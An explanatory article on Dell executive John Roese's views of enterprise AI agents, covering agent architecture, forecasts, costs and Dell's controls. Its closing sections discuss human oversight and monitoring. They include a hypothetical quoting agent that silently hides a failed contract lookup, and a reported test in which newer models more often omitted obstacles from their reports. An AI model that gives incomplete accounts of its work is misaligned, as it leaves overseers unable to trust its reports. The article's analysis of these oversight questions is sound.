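# John Roese on AI agents and the enterprise built around them

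## From chatbots to agents: how Roese's view developed

John Roese is global chief technology officer and chief AI officer of Dell Technologies, the American maker of computers, servers and data storage. Since late 2024 he has argued that companies will move from chatbots, which help employees find and use information, to AI agents, software that receives an objective and carries out the work autonomously. He has developed this view mostly in interviews, podcasts and yearly forecasts, so readers can compare his predictions with what he reported about Dell at the time.

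Roese came to the subject as an engineer and executive. His official Dell biography, *John Roese*, lists earlier posts at companies including Nortel, Broadcom and Enterasys. As chief technology officer, he runs research and long-range strategy. He also became chief AI officer around 2024, a role in which he has to make AI work inside Dell now. In FastForward's *Dell's CTO and chief AI officer has one foot in the present*, he recalled moving his whole applied research team to building AI applications, which left Dell with practically no research organization for a while. Dell calls itself "Customer Zero", the first user of what it recommends. Roese told Axios (2025) that nobody had a playbook for such a change, and that Dell would have no credibility with customers unless it adopted the technology early and visibly.

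Roese does not expect to keep the title of chief AI officer. In a May 2025 interview for SiliconANGLE's *From avatars to AI factories* (2025), he called the job "time-bounded" and expected it to last several more years. He told Jackson (2026), in *AI will fade, says Dell Technologies' ephemeral Chief AI Officer*, that he hoped companies would stop needing the post in two or three years, and compared it to having a chief internet officer.

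Roese's account of Dell's experience is also a sales argument, because Dell sells much of the equipment on which he says agents should run. In *Everyday AI woes*, his written forecast for 2025, he told companies that they must upgrade their infrastructure for agents, from data centres to PCs with AI processors. He was more direct in an interview for CRN's *Agentic AI Is A Storage Win For Partners*, a trade piece for firms that resell such equipment, where he said that a group of agents uses about ten times as much computing as a chatbot and that the knowledge they build up needs fast storage that never goes idle. In *AI agents at Dell* (Albertson, 2026), Arthur Lewis, who heads Dell's infrastructure business, said that its product portfolio grew out of Dell's own use of AI.

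Some of his interviewers also have commercial ties to Dell. theCUBE, the video studio of the technology news outlet SiliconANGLE, has interviewed him repeatedly. SiliconANGLE discloses that theCUBE is a paid media partner for Dell's annual conference and that Dell is the main sponsor of the coverage, but says sponsors have no editorial control. Jon Krohn hosted Roese twice in 2025. The spring episode, the Super Data Science Podcast's *Multi-Agent Teams, Quantum Computing and the Future of Work* (2025), carried advertising for the Dell AI Factory with NVIDIA, a package of AI hardware and software. In the December episode, *Beyond "Agent Washing"* (2025), Krohn mentioned that he and Roese had recorded a television advertisement for the same product. These ties don't make Roese's claims false, but nearly every figure about Dell's internal AI comes from him or his colleagues, and Krohn did not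 challenge the ones he heard. Roese's admissions that something has not happened yet go against Dell's interest, so they probably deserve more trust than his forecasts.

### Eight hundred ideas

Dell had experimented with AI for years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Roese told the Super Data Science Podcast that Dell's business units ran between 500 and 1,000 AI projects in a typical year, and that 80% of them had no effect on the business. He did not mind, because they took little time and made staff comfortable with the technology. After ChatGPT's release, founder Michael Dell wrote to the whole company that generative AI was important. Employees responded with about 800 ideas, and Roese joked that having watched an episode of *Star Trek* seemed to be the only qualification for proposing one.

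His team first tried to pick the best of the 800 ideas but gave up because it had no context for ranking them. It then asked where Dell *should* apply AI, instead of where it could. Dell wanted more profit and revenue, lower costs and less regulatory risk, and most of that depended on four areas: supply chain, sales, services and engineering. In each area, the team looked for a process worth improving, then went back to the list for ideas that fitted. It left functions such as human resources for later.

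Dell dropped more than nine in ten of its ideas, but accounts differ on how many projects survived. Krohn put the number at eight. FastForward later reported close to 30 running at scale, out of 700 to 900 ideas and experiments, and Roese said under 30 in December 2025. Krohn's figure may describe the first batch.

Sales is the best example of the method. Dell studied how its 20,000 sellers spent their working days and found that they were good with customers but spent too little time with them. Roese said in ITPro's *There's been tremendous agent washing* that preparation took 40% of their time. So Dell left the selling to people and built an assistant, Dell Sales Chat, to speed up the preparation. Sales was the last of the four areas to go live, because Dell had to repair the underlying data first. Roese told CRN that the whole sales force adopted the assistant.

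Dell allows plenty of experiments but draws what Roese calls a bright line between an experiment and production, where the company commits serious money and comes to depend on the result. A project needs a measurable return to cross that line. Kell (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Dell settles this question before it considers how advanced the technology is, whether to fund the project or whether the lawyers approve. A project must also fit the way Dell wants to work in future. Roese says he would refuse even a tool that saved a lot of money by covering up a bad process. Technical, security and regulatory checks come after that. He justifies the order by what he calls a flywheel, in which early projects earn the money for later ones, and the later ones are cheaper because they reuse the same technology.

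The rule is biased towards benefits that are easy to count, and Roese accepts that. He told Krohn that a happier sales force is meaningless as a goal unless Dell can measure it.

### Data and skills

By spring 2025 Roese had a theory of why agents would matter more than chatbots. He told the Super Data Science Podcast that a company differs from its rivals in its proprietary data and the skills of its people. At Dell, the data include the customer list and source code, and the skills include its engineers' ability to cool a computer.

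Chatbots work on a company's data, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software fetches relevant company documents and gives them to a large language model, a model trained on large amounts of text, before it answers. A technician with an urgent question, for example, can get an answer from a chatbot instead of searching through a pile of service manuals. Almost all the AI Dell then had in production was of this kind.

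In Roese's theory, agents digitize skills. A company would take a task that an expert knows how to perform and hand it to software that works out the steps itself. He compared agents to driverless airport trains and to self-driving cars confined to one part of a city, which succeed because their job is limited. He thought software equivalent to a well-rounded person was a long way off. At a briefing covered in CRN Asia's *Dell Technologies expects a more focused AI era for 2025*, he said that agents would not replace older tools such as chatbots and might make heavy use of them.

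The line between data and skills is less firm than this suggests. In October 2026 Roese explained to theCUBE how Dell now captures expertise (Faye, 2026, *AI operating model*). Dell's specialists help to write its practices into "skill files", which are plain-text instructions for an agent on how Dell prices a deal, writes code or serves a customer. He said such a file is valuable because other people do not know what is in it, which is how he had earlier described proprietary data. A skill seems to become data once someone writes it down, and a text file is much easier to steal than the expertise of a team of engineers. Only the theory's distinction about who does the work still holds.

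### Telling an agent from a chatbot

Roese calls the older tools "reactive AI". A person asks, the software answers, and the person still does the job. He describes that person as "in the loop". With an agent, the person moves "on the loop", setting the objective and checking the result at the end. Dell's fuller definition lists four technical components, but when Roese says that something is not an agent, he cites its lack of autonomy.

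Dell Sales Chat is reactive. It can find and draft material for a customer meeting, but it works only when a seller prompts it, and the seller still has to decide what to ask next and then do the selling.

One of Dell's first agent systems, which wrote research reports, mostly passes Roese's test. FastForward describes the system's first assignment, a study of privacy on AI PCs. A technical agent looked for the latest research, and an editorial agent compiled it into a report. The system checked and debated the accuracy of its findings. People configured it and reviewed the result, and their work fell by 70%. But a person also refined the prompts and dealt with bottlenecks, so someone was still partly in the loop. Autonomy looks like a matter of degree here, and a yes-or-no test doesn't show how much help a system needed.

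The test is the basis of his complaint about "agent washing", the practice of selling or describing ordinary AI tools as agents. On the Super Data Science Podcast in December 2025, he said customers had told him they were running thousands of autonomous agents, but he was fairly certain these were useful tools instead. He thinks the confusion is harmful because a company that believes it already has agents will not prepare for real ones.

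This complaint is reasonable, though Roese himself had used the term more loosely. In his forecast for 2025, he counted consumer virtual assistants, chatbots and navigation apps among "early agent approaches". The stricter definition also suits Dell, because customers who accept it have more left to buy.

### What he forecast and what happened

On 9 December 2024 Roese presented his predictions for 2025 in a webinar. Malinga (2024), in *Tech 'big bang' to bring rise of artificial intelligence PCs*, reported him saying that more advanced agents would emerge in 2025, working autonomously and in teams, and that companies should buy AI PCs to benefit. He also predicted that "agentic" would be the word of the year in AI. Dell itself was at an early stage. Another Dell leader wrote in the company's *My 2025 Tech Predictions* that it was "experimenting with agents" to sort through content and code.

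His expectations rose during 2025. In March he invited Axios to imagine a personal finance agent that deals with an agent at the US tax authority, so that taxes "just happen continuously". Later in the year CRN reported a much firmer prediction, that agents would be deployed throughout major enterprises by the end of 2025. CRN was paraphrasing, so Roese may have put it more carefully.

Roese's forecast about the word came true, but by his own account the one about deployment did not. When Krohn opened the December 2025 episode by calling the previous year's predictions "spot on", Roese answered that the prediction had concerned the word and that autonomous work "has not fully manifested". He said that real autonomous systems existed in some cases and that people would probably experience them firsthand in 2026. His written predictions for 2026, which Dell published on 10 December 2025, made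 a similarly modest claim about the year just ending, saying that agentic AI had "entered the scene", according to the text in TahawulTech. The deployment forecast could still be called correct if chatbots counted as agents, but Roese had ruled out counting them.

Dell chose "governance" as its word for 2026, as Computer Weekly's *Dell CTO's 2026 predictions highlight AI opportunities* reported. Governance here means the rules a company uses to select and control its AI projects. But Roese did not become more cautious about agents themselves. He announced an "autonomous agent era" in CRN India's *Dell Technologies' 2026 predictions and APJC perspectives*, and in May 2026 he called fully autonomous AI "now very real" in SiliconANGLE's *Stop bolting AI onto brownfield and start treating legacy as a feeder*.

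By the middle of 2026, Roese was describing stages of autonomy. In *Agentic AI in the Real World*, a Dell podcast, he said that businesses were entering "tactical autonomy", a first phase in which people still supply the intent and validate the outcome while agents do more of the work in between. He guessed that in about a third of his conversations, customers could now show that AI was making a difference. That figure covers AI of every kind, and companies that meet Dell's chief AI officer are not a random sample. In October, Kovar (2026), in *Dell Supercharges Enterprise AI Push With New Agents, Accelerated Data Prep*, reported a Dell survey in which half of business and IT decision makers lacked a clear plan for AI, data and security. Neither figure measures how widely companies had deployed agents by then.

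Roese has consistently treated AI adoption as mainly a management problem. In 2024, when the subject was still chatbots, he said in ITPro's *The big obstacle isn't anything technical* that the lack of a clear plan was holding companies back. In October 2026 he told theCUBE that a company that adds agents without reorganizing its work will have "a bad experience". The expected date of the autonomous enterprise, however, slipped by about a year.

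### How long has Dell run agents?

Roese's authority on this subject rests on Dell's own use of agents, and the public statements about it look inconsistent at first:

- **April 2025.** Roese told the Super Data Science Podcast that Dell had built its first autonomous agents over a year earlier. Others had followed, including agents that ran computer-controlled machine tools and a system that at one point grew to 1,600 agents. They were "not necessarily fully in production".
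- **11 December 2025.** SiliconANGLE's *From POC purgatory to payoff* (2025) reported that Dell had been running fully autonomous agents for more than a year and a half.
- **30 December 2025.** In Krohn's second episode, Roese spoke of preparing price quotes and solving complex support problems as probably the first fully autonomous uses that "will come live in Dell".
- **Around the turn of the year.** Roese told ITPro that Dell had put coordination agents, which keep a team of people and machines on track, into production. It was also beginning to use hygiene agents, which do simple upkeep, on its customer records.

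The difference between experiment and production reconciles most of this. Agents that Dell built in early 2024 could well have been running for over a year and a half by December 2025 without crossing Roese's bright line. His own words in the SiliconANGLE article support this reading. He speaks of "experimenting and developing", and the phrase about running agents is the outlet's paraphrase.

The coordination agents are harder to reconcile with this account, because if they were already in production, the quoting and support systems would not be Dell's first live agents. Roese may not have counted coordination agents as fully autonomous uses, since they do not do the main work themselves. The ITPro interview may also be later than the podcast. He did not explain the difference in either the interview or the podcast.

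Later reports do not independently support the longer history. Albertson (2026), in *Autonomous agents are redefining work and jobs*, wrote in June 2026 that Dell had run fully autonomous agents for "close to two years", and Faye gave the same length of time four months later. Each article links back to the SiliconANGLE report before it, so this is probably one claim repeated. In the mid-2026 Dell podcast, Roese said "we *now* have agents running" (emphasis added) and counted Dell among the organizations starting to move into production.

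Dell therefore seems to have had about two years of experience building autonomous agents by mid-2026, but perhaps only about six months of relying on them in its business. The financial gains Roese cites from the results Dell reported in March 2025 came before Dell relied on agents, when nearly all its AI in production was still reactive.

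## What an agent consists of and how agents work together

Roese judges whether something is an agent by its autonomy, but he also has a technical account of the parts an agent needs. He gave the fullest version in the December 2025 episode of the Super Data Science Podcast, where he described an agent as a software system with four components:

- A large language model provides communication, general knowledge and much of the reasoning.
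- A knowledge graph, which stores facts and the links between them, provides specialist knowledge and memory.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, connects the agent to tools and outside data.
- Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, carries messages between agents and lets them delegate tasks to each other.

From the start, Roese wanted agents to work in teams. Lopez Research's *Dell Technologies Chief AI Officer Shares Insight Delivering Successful AI Implementations* (2024) summarized his view that agents could have job descriptions and interact like a human team. But in spring 2025 he described only the model, the graph and the tools as parts of an agent, and treated communication between agents as something the industry still lacked. By December he thought this communication was probably the most important component.

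### Preparing a quote

Roese often uses price quotes as an example, because preparing one involves several departments and many tools. In theCUBE's mid-2026 interview *John Roese, Dell Technologies*, he counted quoting among the most complex work agents do, and said such work needs several agents and very accurate knowledge graphs.

Suppose a hospital group emails Dell to ask for 500 laptops and 20 servers, delivered to three sites by the end of the quarter. The language model turns the email into a list of requirements and identifies missing details, such as how much memory the servers need. The knowledge graph links the customer to its contract, the contract to the agreed discounts, and each server to the parts that fit it. These facts are not on the internet, so a model without the graph would have to guess them.

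The agent then uses MCP to look up current prices and stock and to create a draft in the sales system. Roese recommended this kind of lookup as an early use of agents in sales in *Exploring the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 conversation with Nicholson. The delivery date depends on the supply chain department, so the sales agent sends that department's agent a task through A2A. The second agent might query a supplier's agent, a use of A2A that Roese described to theCUBE in December 2025. A person checks the finished quote.

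An agent needs some way to do each of these things, but not these particular technologies. Roese allows for an interface similar to MCP. Dell built its first agents before April 2024, while Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and Google announced A2A in April 2025. According to the spring 2025 episode of the Super Data Science Podcast, Dell's agents exchanged readable text in JSON, a common data format, so people could follow the conversation and join in.

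### Is an agent a feature of a language model?

Roese sees two camps in the industry, both of which want agents to be autonomous. One treats an agent as a feature of a language model, so that the model plans the work, uses the tools and finishes the job. His own camp treats the model as one part of a larger system. Roese conceded that the first view "might be true", but he did not find it useful, and he mocked the idea that everything can happen inside a "black box of magic".

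Roese's main argument is that an agent needs specialist knowledge in addition to a model, because every company can use the same models and a model alone gives each company the same competent generalist. He told theCUBE that the knowledge graph is usually what makes an agent a specialist, in cancer medicine for example. In Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI is driving rethink of enterprise architecture and tokenomics*, he said that companies only run finished models for their agents and do not train them. An agent therefore also needs memory outside the model to keep what it learns on the job.

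The case for the other camp has grown stronger since Roese drew this distinction. The leading models of 2026 can plan long tasks, choose tools and recover from failed steps with much less help than earlier models needed. Developers used to write elaborate software to guide weaker models through each step, and better models have made much of it unnecessary. A model can also divide a job among copies of itself and keep its notes in ordinary text files, without A2A or a knowledge graph. If most of the improvement comes from the model, it is reasonable to see the other parts as accessories.

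In December 2025, Krohn said that AI could complete tasks that take a person two to four hours, with 50% accuracy, and that this length was doubling every seven months. (Leading models have since gone well beyond that length.) Roese replied that teams of agents also widen the range of tasks, because a team can use many tools and work across departments.

Even the best model depends on other software to act. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request, which a separate program carries out. The program returns the result, and the model then produces its next step. The program also controls which tools the model can use. In this sense Roese is right that an agent is a system, though the software around the model can be quite small.

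The model-centred view fits software development best, because most of what a coding agent needs is in the specification and the existing code, and it can run tests to find its mistakes. Preparing a quote is harder because the contract terms may be spread over several databases, and nobody may notice a wrong discount until the customer has accepted it. Roese's position is therefore strong as advice on building agents for a company, but weaker as a definition of agents in general. He seemed to narrow it in May 2026, when he told SiliconANGLE that an agent with only a language model "is not an enterprise agent".

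### The knowledge layer

SiliconANGLE reported from the same interview that the hardest part of building advanced agents has been turning a company's knowledge into graphs that agents can use. Roese places these graphs in what he calls the knowledge layer, along with the agents' memory and vector databases, which store text as numbers so that software can search it by meaning. The layer sits between the systems of record, where a company keeps its original data, and the computers that run its AI. IT-Online reported his view that companies had built these components ad hoc and would begin to treat them as a separate layer in 2026.

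Roese told Krohn that agents also write to the layer. Krohn had at first imagined a one-way flow, in which a nightly job copies fresh data into it. Roese had explained the process to CRN earlier in 2025. A company gives its agents manuals and other material as a graph. When an agent solves a problem, it adds links that record its path through the material, and it can follow the same path next time. Roese calls this developing a skill. Dell's machine-tool agents used this method to record how they had switched the machine on.

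Companies usually put this kind of layer beside the original database. Roese would put it beside the AI computing, because agents use the layer all the time while the database feeds it only occasionally. By May 2026 he had given Computer Weekly another reason: GPUs, the expensive processors that run AI models, sit idle when data reaches them too slowly.

Working from a copy of the data makes sense for an agent that makes thousands of small lookups in service manuals, but it works less well for facts that change by the hour. A quoting agent that relied on yesterday's copy could promise laptops that Dell sold this morning, so it has to check stock in the original system, which takes longer.

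A more serious problem is that Roese wants the graph to be both the agents' source of truth and their memory. If an agent uses a bad method to close a case and records the steps, other agents may treat the mistake as fact. A company would have to keep approved facts separate from the agents' notes, or check the notes before other agents use them. It would also need to back up the graph, because what the agents have added may exist nowhere else.

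The skill files that Roese described in October 2026 take over part of this job. They are written in Markdown, a simple text format. According to Faye, Roese said that an agent with such a file follows the rules that set Dell apart instead of working generically. For the hospital's quote, the graph would hold the customer's contract, and a skill file would explain when a discount needs approval.

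The files probably supplement knowledge graphs. Two weeks before that interview appeared, Dell added knowledge-graph products to its data platform (Albertson, 2026, *Agentic era*). *Dell gives AI agents a broader view of enterprise data* (Patrizio, 2026) described the aim as a more complete view of corporate data for agents. The launch doesn't prove that Dell's own agents use both files and graphs, but Dell would be unlikely to add graph products if it had given up on graphs.

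Skill files seem to replace one of Roese's earlier ideas. In 2025 he emphasized skills that agents develop for themselves as they work. By May 2026 he was saying that Dell gave its agents digitized processes to consult "rather than letting them invent", because this made the agents more predictable. In October Dell's specialists were helping to write down the skills. The change looks sensible, because a specialist can read and correct a text file much more easily than a path through a graph.

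### What Dell has built

Roese has described several of Dell's multi-agent experiments but says little about how well they worked. The 1,600-agent system grew to that size because Dell allowed agents to bring in others when a task needed another skill, which Roese calls hiring. He did not tell Krohn what the problem was, what the system cost or whether 1,600 agents did better than 16 would have. He gave no error rate for the agents that learned to run machine tools and did not compare them with a machinist.

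Of the three, only the two-agent research writer has a reported result, a 70% cut in people's work. Roese says that every system Dell built involved at least two agents and a person. He concludes from the experiments that agents, like people, are most valuable in groups. That may be true, but he reported no comparison with a single agent given the same task and amount of computing.

He made a much larger claim in the mid-2026 Dell podcast. He said earlier coding tools had made Dell's engineers perhaps 20% or 30% more efficient, but that coding agents could in some cases make an engineering organization a hundred times more effective. He named no project and did not say what Dell had measured, which is odd because he won't put a project into production without a measurable return.

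### Common standards

Plain text in JSON may be enough while one team controls all the agents. In spring 2025 Roese listed what was still missing for agents that belong to different companies:

- authentication, so that an agent can prove its identity;
- authorization, so that a company can set what an outside agent may do;
- a way to share knowledge between agents that work for different companies;
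- task instructions that both a Dell agent and a partner's agent can follow.

Roese thought the industry could adapt existing tools to fill most of these gaps. For shared knowledge, he suggested homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data while it stays encrypted. Google had announced A2A the day before the recording, and he found it promising. He was "100% confident" that by the end of 2025 the industry would have at least de facto approaches to trustworthy interaction between agents. He said these would not have to cover every unusual case, as long as Dell and its partners could rely on them.

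Common protocols did arrive quickly. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025. AGNTCY, a framework for connecting agents from different suppliers, followed in July. In December, Anthropic gave MCP to a new body under the same foundation. By then OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all supported MCP, and it had become a de facto standard for connecting AI to tools. A2A had many backers too, though a company can endorse a protocol without using it much.

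The part of the forecast about trustworthiness did not come true on time. At the end of December 2025, Roese said that MCP "isn't really enterprise grade yet" and still needed a lot of security work, so Dell ran it inside its own controlled environment. In the mid-2026 podcast, he said that Dell had also defined its own universal identity and policy for agents. A2A helps with task instructions because it gives agents a common format for describing what they can do and for passing on work. It helps much less with deciding which knowledge two companies should let their agents share.

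Dell's part in A2A and MCP was smaller than some coverage suggests. ITPro wrote that Dell's work on agents had included the "development and delivery" of both, but Roese credits Google and Anthropic with introducing them. When A2A appeared, he said only that Dell knew "a bit about that". Dell's documented role is in AGNTCY, which Roese wrote in a post for Dell that the company had joined as a "formative member" alongside Cisco, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat when the project moved to the Linux Foundation.

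Roese expects "AI fabrics" to come next. In the mid-2026 podcast he defined them only as agents working as a collective, and he gave no date. He may mean something like the network he described to theCUBE in December 2025, through which billions of agents would find each other and share information securely. That would go beyond Dell's ensembles, which are groups of agents working on one task. If he only means teams of agents, the idea is not new, because he has been describing those since 2024.

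### What agents cost to run

Teams of agents use far more computing than chatbots, and companies usually pay for it by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Roese said in the Dell podcast that a very active agent might use 30 million tokens in a day, while others use a few hundred. ITPro's *Could rising token costs boost interest in on-premises hardware?* mentions a team of ten agents that used one billion tokens in a day, which cost $3,400. At that average price, the very active agent Roese described would cost about $100 a day, or $37,000 a year.

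He concludes that a company should send each piece of work to the cheapest model that can do it well. An expensive frontier model might write the specification for a new product, while a small open model on the company's own machines handles routine coding. Dell can choose from five pricing arrangements, three of which have a fixed cost. It can also run agents that clean up customer records on nights and weekends, when some of its GPUs are idle. He told theCUBE that paying an outside supplier for the same work might mean spending "$12 to solve a 50 cent problem".

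This is also a good practical argument for his definition of an agent, because a company can switch models from task to task much more easily if it keeps its knowledge, tools and memory outside the models.

The size of the savings is less certain. Roese says a token from an outside service may cost a thousand times as much as one from an open model in a data centre, even though the two are "very similar". They are similar only if the cheaper model can do the job, since a weak model that needs five attempts, or a person to repair its work, may cost more per finished task. The weekend capacity is free only in the sense that the company has already paid for the GPUs.

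Roese also told Computer Weekly that "there's no path where it becomes cheaper to do AI". Yet Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, said in a keynote reported by Dell that model prices had fallen by roughly 80% in a year. Both can be right, because if agents use ten times as many tokens as chatbots, as Roese has estimated, a company that pays a fifth of the old price still has twice the bill. Falling prices also make it riskier to buy hardware that takes years to pay for itself.

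Dell has an obvious interest here because it sells hardware. When Clarke presented the choice of where to run tokens as one of the most important a company will make, analysts at theCUBE Research called this "perhaps a bit self-serving". The cost problem is real, though, even at Dell. Agrawal (2026) reported in *Dell Stopped Selling Boxes. It Started Selling the Place Where Tokens Run* that Clarke admitted Dell's engineers had used up a month's tokens in a few hours.

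Some of what Roese says would also discourage a large purchase. He told Computer Weekly that Dell's biggest internal workload serves 40,000 people with only 16 GPUs, and that companies do not need thousands. His advice to match the model to the task would help even a company with no servers of its own, since cloud suppliers offer both cheap and expensive models. Whether that company should buy hardware depends largely on how many hours a week it could keep the machines busy.

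## Reliability, human oversight and accountability

Agents that run through nights and weekends do most of their work while nobody is watching. Roese told the Super Data Science Podcast in December 2025 that once a person moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, their only remaining involvement is "intent and validation". For the hospital's quote, a salesperson would tell the agent what the quote should achieve and check the result before it went out.

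Roese has not always insisted on human validation. In spring 2025 he told the Super Data Science Podcast that an agent might work on a task "in perpetuity" and never return it to a person. By mid-2026 he said on the Dell podcast that any autonomous system would always have human intent and human validation.

The later position is safer, but it leaves open how much a person has to check. Suppose agents prepare 1,000 quotes a day, ten of them contain a mistake, and a reviewer reads 50 at random. The reviewer will miss all ten on about 60% of days. Sampling shows over time how often the agents make mistakes, but it doesn't stop most of those mistakes from reaching customers. Reading every quote would stop more of them, but it would take up much of the time the agents save.

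Dell already faces this pressure. In November 2026, Kennedy reported in *Dell privacy chief* that Lavonne Burke, who heads privacy at Dell, did not think she could have "a team big enough" to keep up with the agents the business wants to release. For practice elsewhere, Faye (2026), in *Dell sees AI agent guardrails as a path to greater autonomy*, cited a theCUBE Research survey of 25 technology and security leaders, in which 19 had autonomous agents in production and none let them take high-risk actions without human approval. The sample is small, but the result is far from limiting human involvement to the start and the end.

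### Training wheels

Roese would not give a new agent full autonomy either. Futurum Group's *Agentic AI* is the transcript of his 2025 conversation with Nicholson and Pattie Maes, a professor at the MIT Media Lab who has argued for software agents since 1994. In it, he said early agents would have "giant training wheels". A company should start with a task that matters but would not put it out of business if the agent failed. It should then work out which tools, data and other agents the task needs before building a prototype in a controlled environment. As people become comfortable with the agent, they can give it more data and let it do more alone.

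Roese expects heavily regulated industries to loosen the constraints more slowly. In the transcript, he says that software development is moving faster because it faces little regulation. In the edited version that Nicholson wrote for Dell, software development is instead an example of a heavily regulated sector. The transcript is probably right, since it fits Roese's usual advice to begin where there are few rules.

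Maes agreed that companies should give agents autonomy gradually, but she wanted people "still in the loop", especially at first. She also wanted agents to report on what they had done and people to audit them regularly. She thought people would always want to stay in charge of their agents. Roese called this a great point and said the technology would fail if people could not trust it.

Roese and Maes differ less than their vocabulary suggests, but Roese's validation mainly checks the outcome, while Maes also wants to know how the agent reached it. For example, an agent could produce a perfect quote after sending the hospital's contract to the wrong supplier. The salesperson would approve the quote, and only an audit would find the leak.

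Roese has not said how many tasks an agent should complete correctly before it gets more freedom. The number is larger than people may expect. An agent that makes mistakes in 1% of quotes still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without one, so a clean record of that length gives reasonable confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. The record also applies only to one model doing one kind of work. If Dell moves the task to a cheaper model, as Roese recommends for routine jobs, it must collect at least some of the evidence again.

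### Can agents correct each other?

Roese expects agents to catch some mistakes before a person has to. In December 2025 he told Krohn that the agents in an ensemble can share a knowledge graph. "The knowledge graph is truth," he said, and "the LLM is opinion." The company also tells the ensemble how to reach decisions, for example as a democracy or an autocracy. If consensus matters and one agent hallucinates, stating something false as fact, the others check the statement against the graph and ignore it. Roese claimed only that this "mitigates a lot of" the problem.

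Taking a majority vote among several agents could reduce errors. Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least three agents err. The chance of exactly three errors is 5.1%, of four 0.6% and of five 0.03%, so the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, less than a third as often as a single agent.

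If all five make the same errors, however, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the company has paid for five agents to get the accuracy of one. Real ensembles probably fall in between. If the agents are all right or all wrong together on half of the questions and err independently on the other half, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time. Adding more agents could not bring that below 10%.

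Krohn was more optimistic than Roese, suggesting that several agents working together could turn 50% accuracy into 99% or more. Voting alone would not do that on yes-or-no questions, because a majority of agents that are each right half the time is also right half the time. Seven independent attempts will include at least one success 99% of the time, but the system still has to identify which attempt succeeded. A knowledge graph can do this for facts it contains, such as the discount in a contract, but is much less help in judging whether the hospital's servers need more memory.

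Comparing against the graph is therefore probably the more valuable half of Roese's idea. But if an agent has written a mistake into the graph, all five will agree on it, which will make the mistake look more credible.

Research gives good reason to doubt that language models make independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying models from several suppliers may help, but it won't make five agents independent. The study's models answered questions without a shared graph, so the 60% doesn't carry over directly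 to Dell's ensembles.

Agents can also fail because they work together badly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of agent teams at work, then applied these categories to more than 1,600 records from seven systems. The failures came from poor design, breakdowns between agents and weak checking of the result. In one of the 14, an agent ignores what another has told it. Roese wants agents to do this when the one that disagrees with the rest is hallucinating, but it does harm if that agent is right.

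Whether a team helps depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with standardized tools and token budgets. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Preparing a quote involves both kinds of work. These studies used older models, so the exact figures have probably changed.

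Roese himself offers much less evidence. He told Krohn that Dell "did some studies" in which ensembles ignored a member that went wrong, but he did not say how many agents or tasks the studies involved or how often the agents erred. His explanation is plausible, but he has given no figure for how much Dell gained.

### Dell's controls

Roese does not rely on agents to police each other. On the mid-2026 Dell podcast, he compared using an agent that a company cannot trust to delegating work to "a random stranger on the street". By December 2025 Dell had written internal guidelines on how to use agents and which technology and identity standards they should follow, though it had not published them. The controls he has described deal with different failures:

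| Control | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A digital identity for every agent | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or an outside agent passes for one of Dell's |
| A common policy | An agent goes beyond its job, or the rules differ between the platforms that agents run on |
| Observability, meaning records of what agents do | A harmful step goes unnoticed because the final result looks fine |
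| Centralized MCP servers | An agent uses its access to tools and data in a way nobody expected |
| Written company processes | An agent invents its own method and does the same job differently each time |
| More latitude for trained developers on approved platforms | Staff choose their own tools for every project, and security and legal reviews become slow and uneven |

The most concrete control is the one on MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. Roese told Krohn that MCP "can do way more than you think it can do". Dell runs its MCP servers in one controlled environment. Every tool request has to pass through it, so Dell can refuse any request, regardless of the model's objective.

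Desai and Riedl (2026) also favour this kind of design. They used agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to identify what could go wrong with AI agents, and then looked for answers in software. They argue that client-server architecture, in which one program has to ask another for what it needs, deals with several of these problems, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent. Faye reported that Dell's chief security officer, John Scimone, similarly recommended "deterministic guardrails" for work that cannot be allowed to fail. Such a guardrail might block any quote with a discount above 30% until a manager approves it, even if the agent has a persuasive reason for the discount.

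Permissions alone, however, do not ensure that an agent acts correctly. An agent that prepares quotes may need permission to send email, but it could still send the wrong thing or send it to the wrong person. In *AI governance shifts to runtime as always-on agents spread*, Anthony (2026) quoted Shiv Agarwal, whose company Singulr AI sells tools for governing agents, as saying that an email to a private account could be "deeply hidden inside an agentic action". Agarwal has a commercial reason to say so, but his point is sound, and a person or other software has to monitor what the agent does while it runs.

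The last control in the table loosens oversight of developers because Dell has tightened oversight of the platforms they use. Roese said in TechTarget's *Dell exec* that if every AI project is "a random adventure", a company needs many lawyers and security staff to prevent mistakes. Dell was therefore about to give trained developers on approved platforms "a lot more latitude to move a lot faster". This is sensible if the platform enforces the important rules. But using an approved platform doesn't ensure that the developer has chosen a suitable task, and it doesn't control agents that employees run elsewhere. Burke called such "shadow agentic AI" one of the scariest things companies have to worry about.

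### When an agent's report leaves something out

Validation works only if the person who checks the result knows what happened. Suppose the quoting agent cannot open the hospital's contract, so it uses last year's discount and submits a quote that does not mention the problem. The agent has a valid identity and has broken no access rule. The salesperson sees a plausible price and approves it.

Recent tests suggest this worry is realistic. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. A company that looked only at improper actions would conclude that the agents had become safer and miss that their reports had become less reliable in at least some situations.

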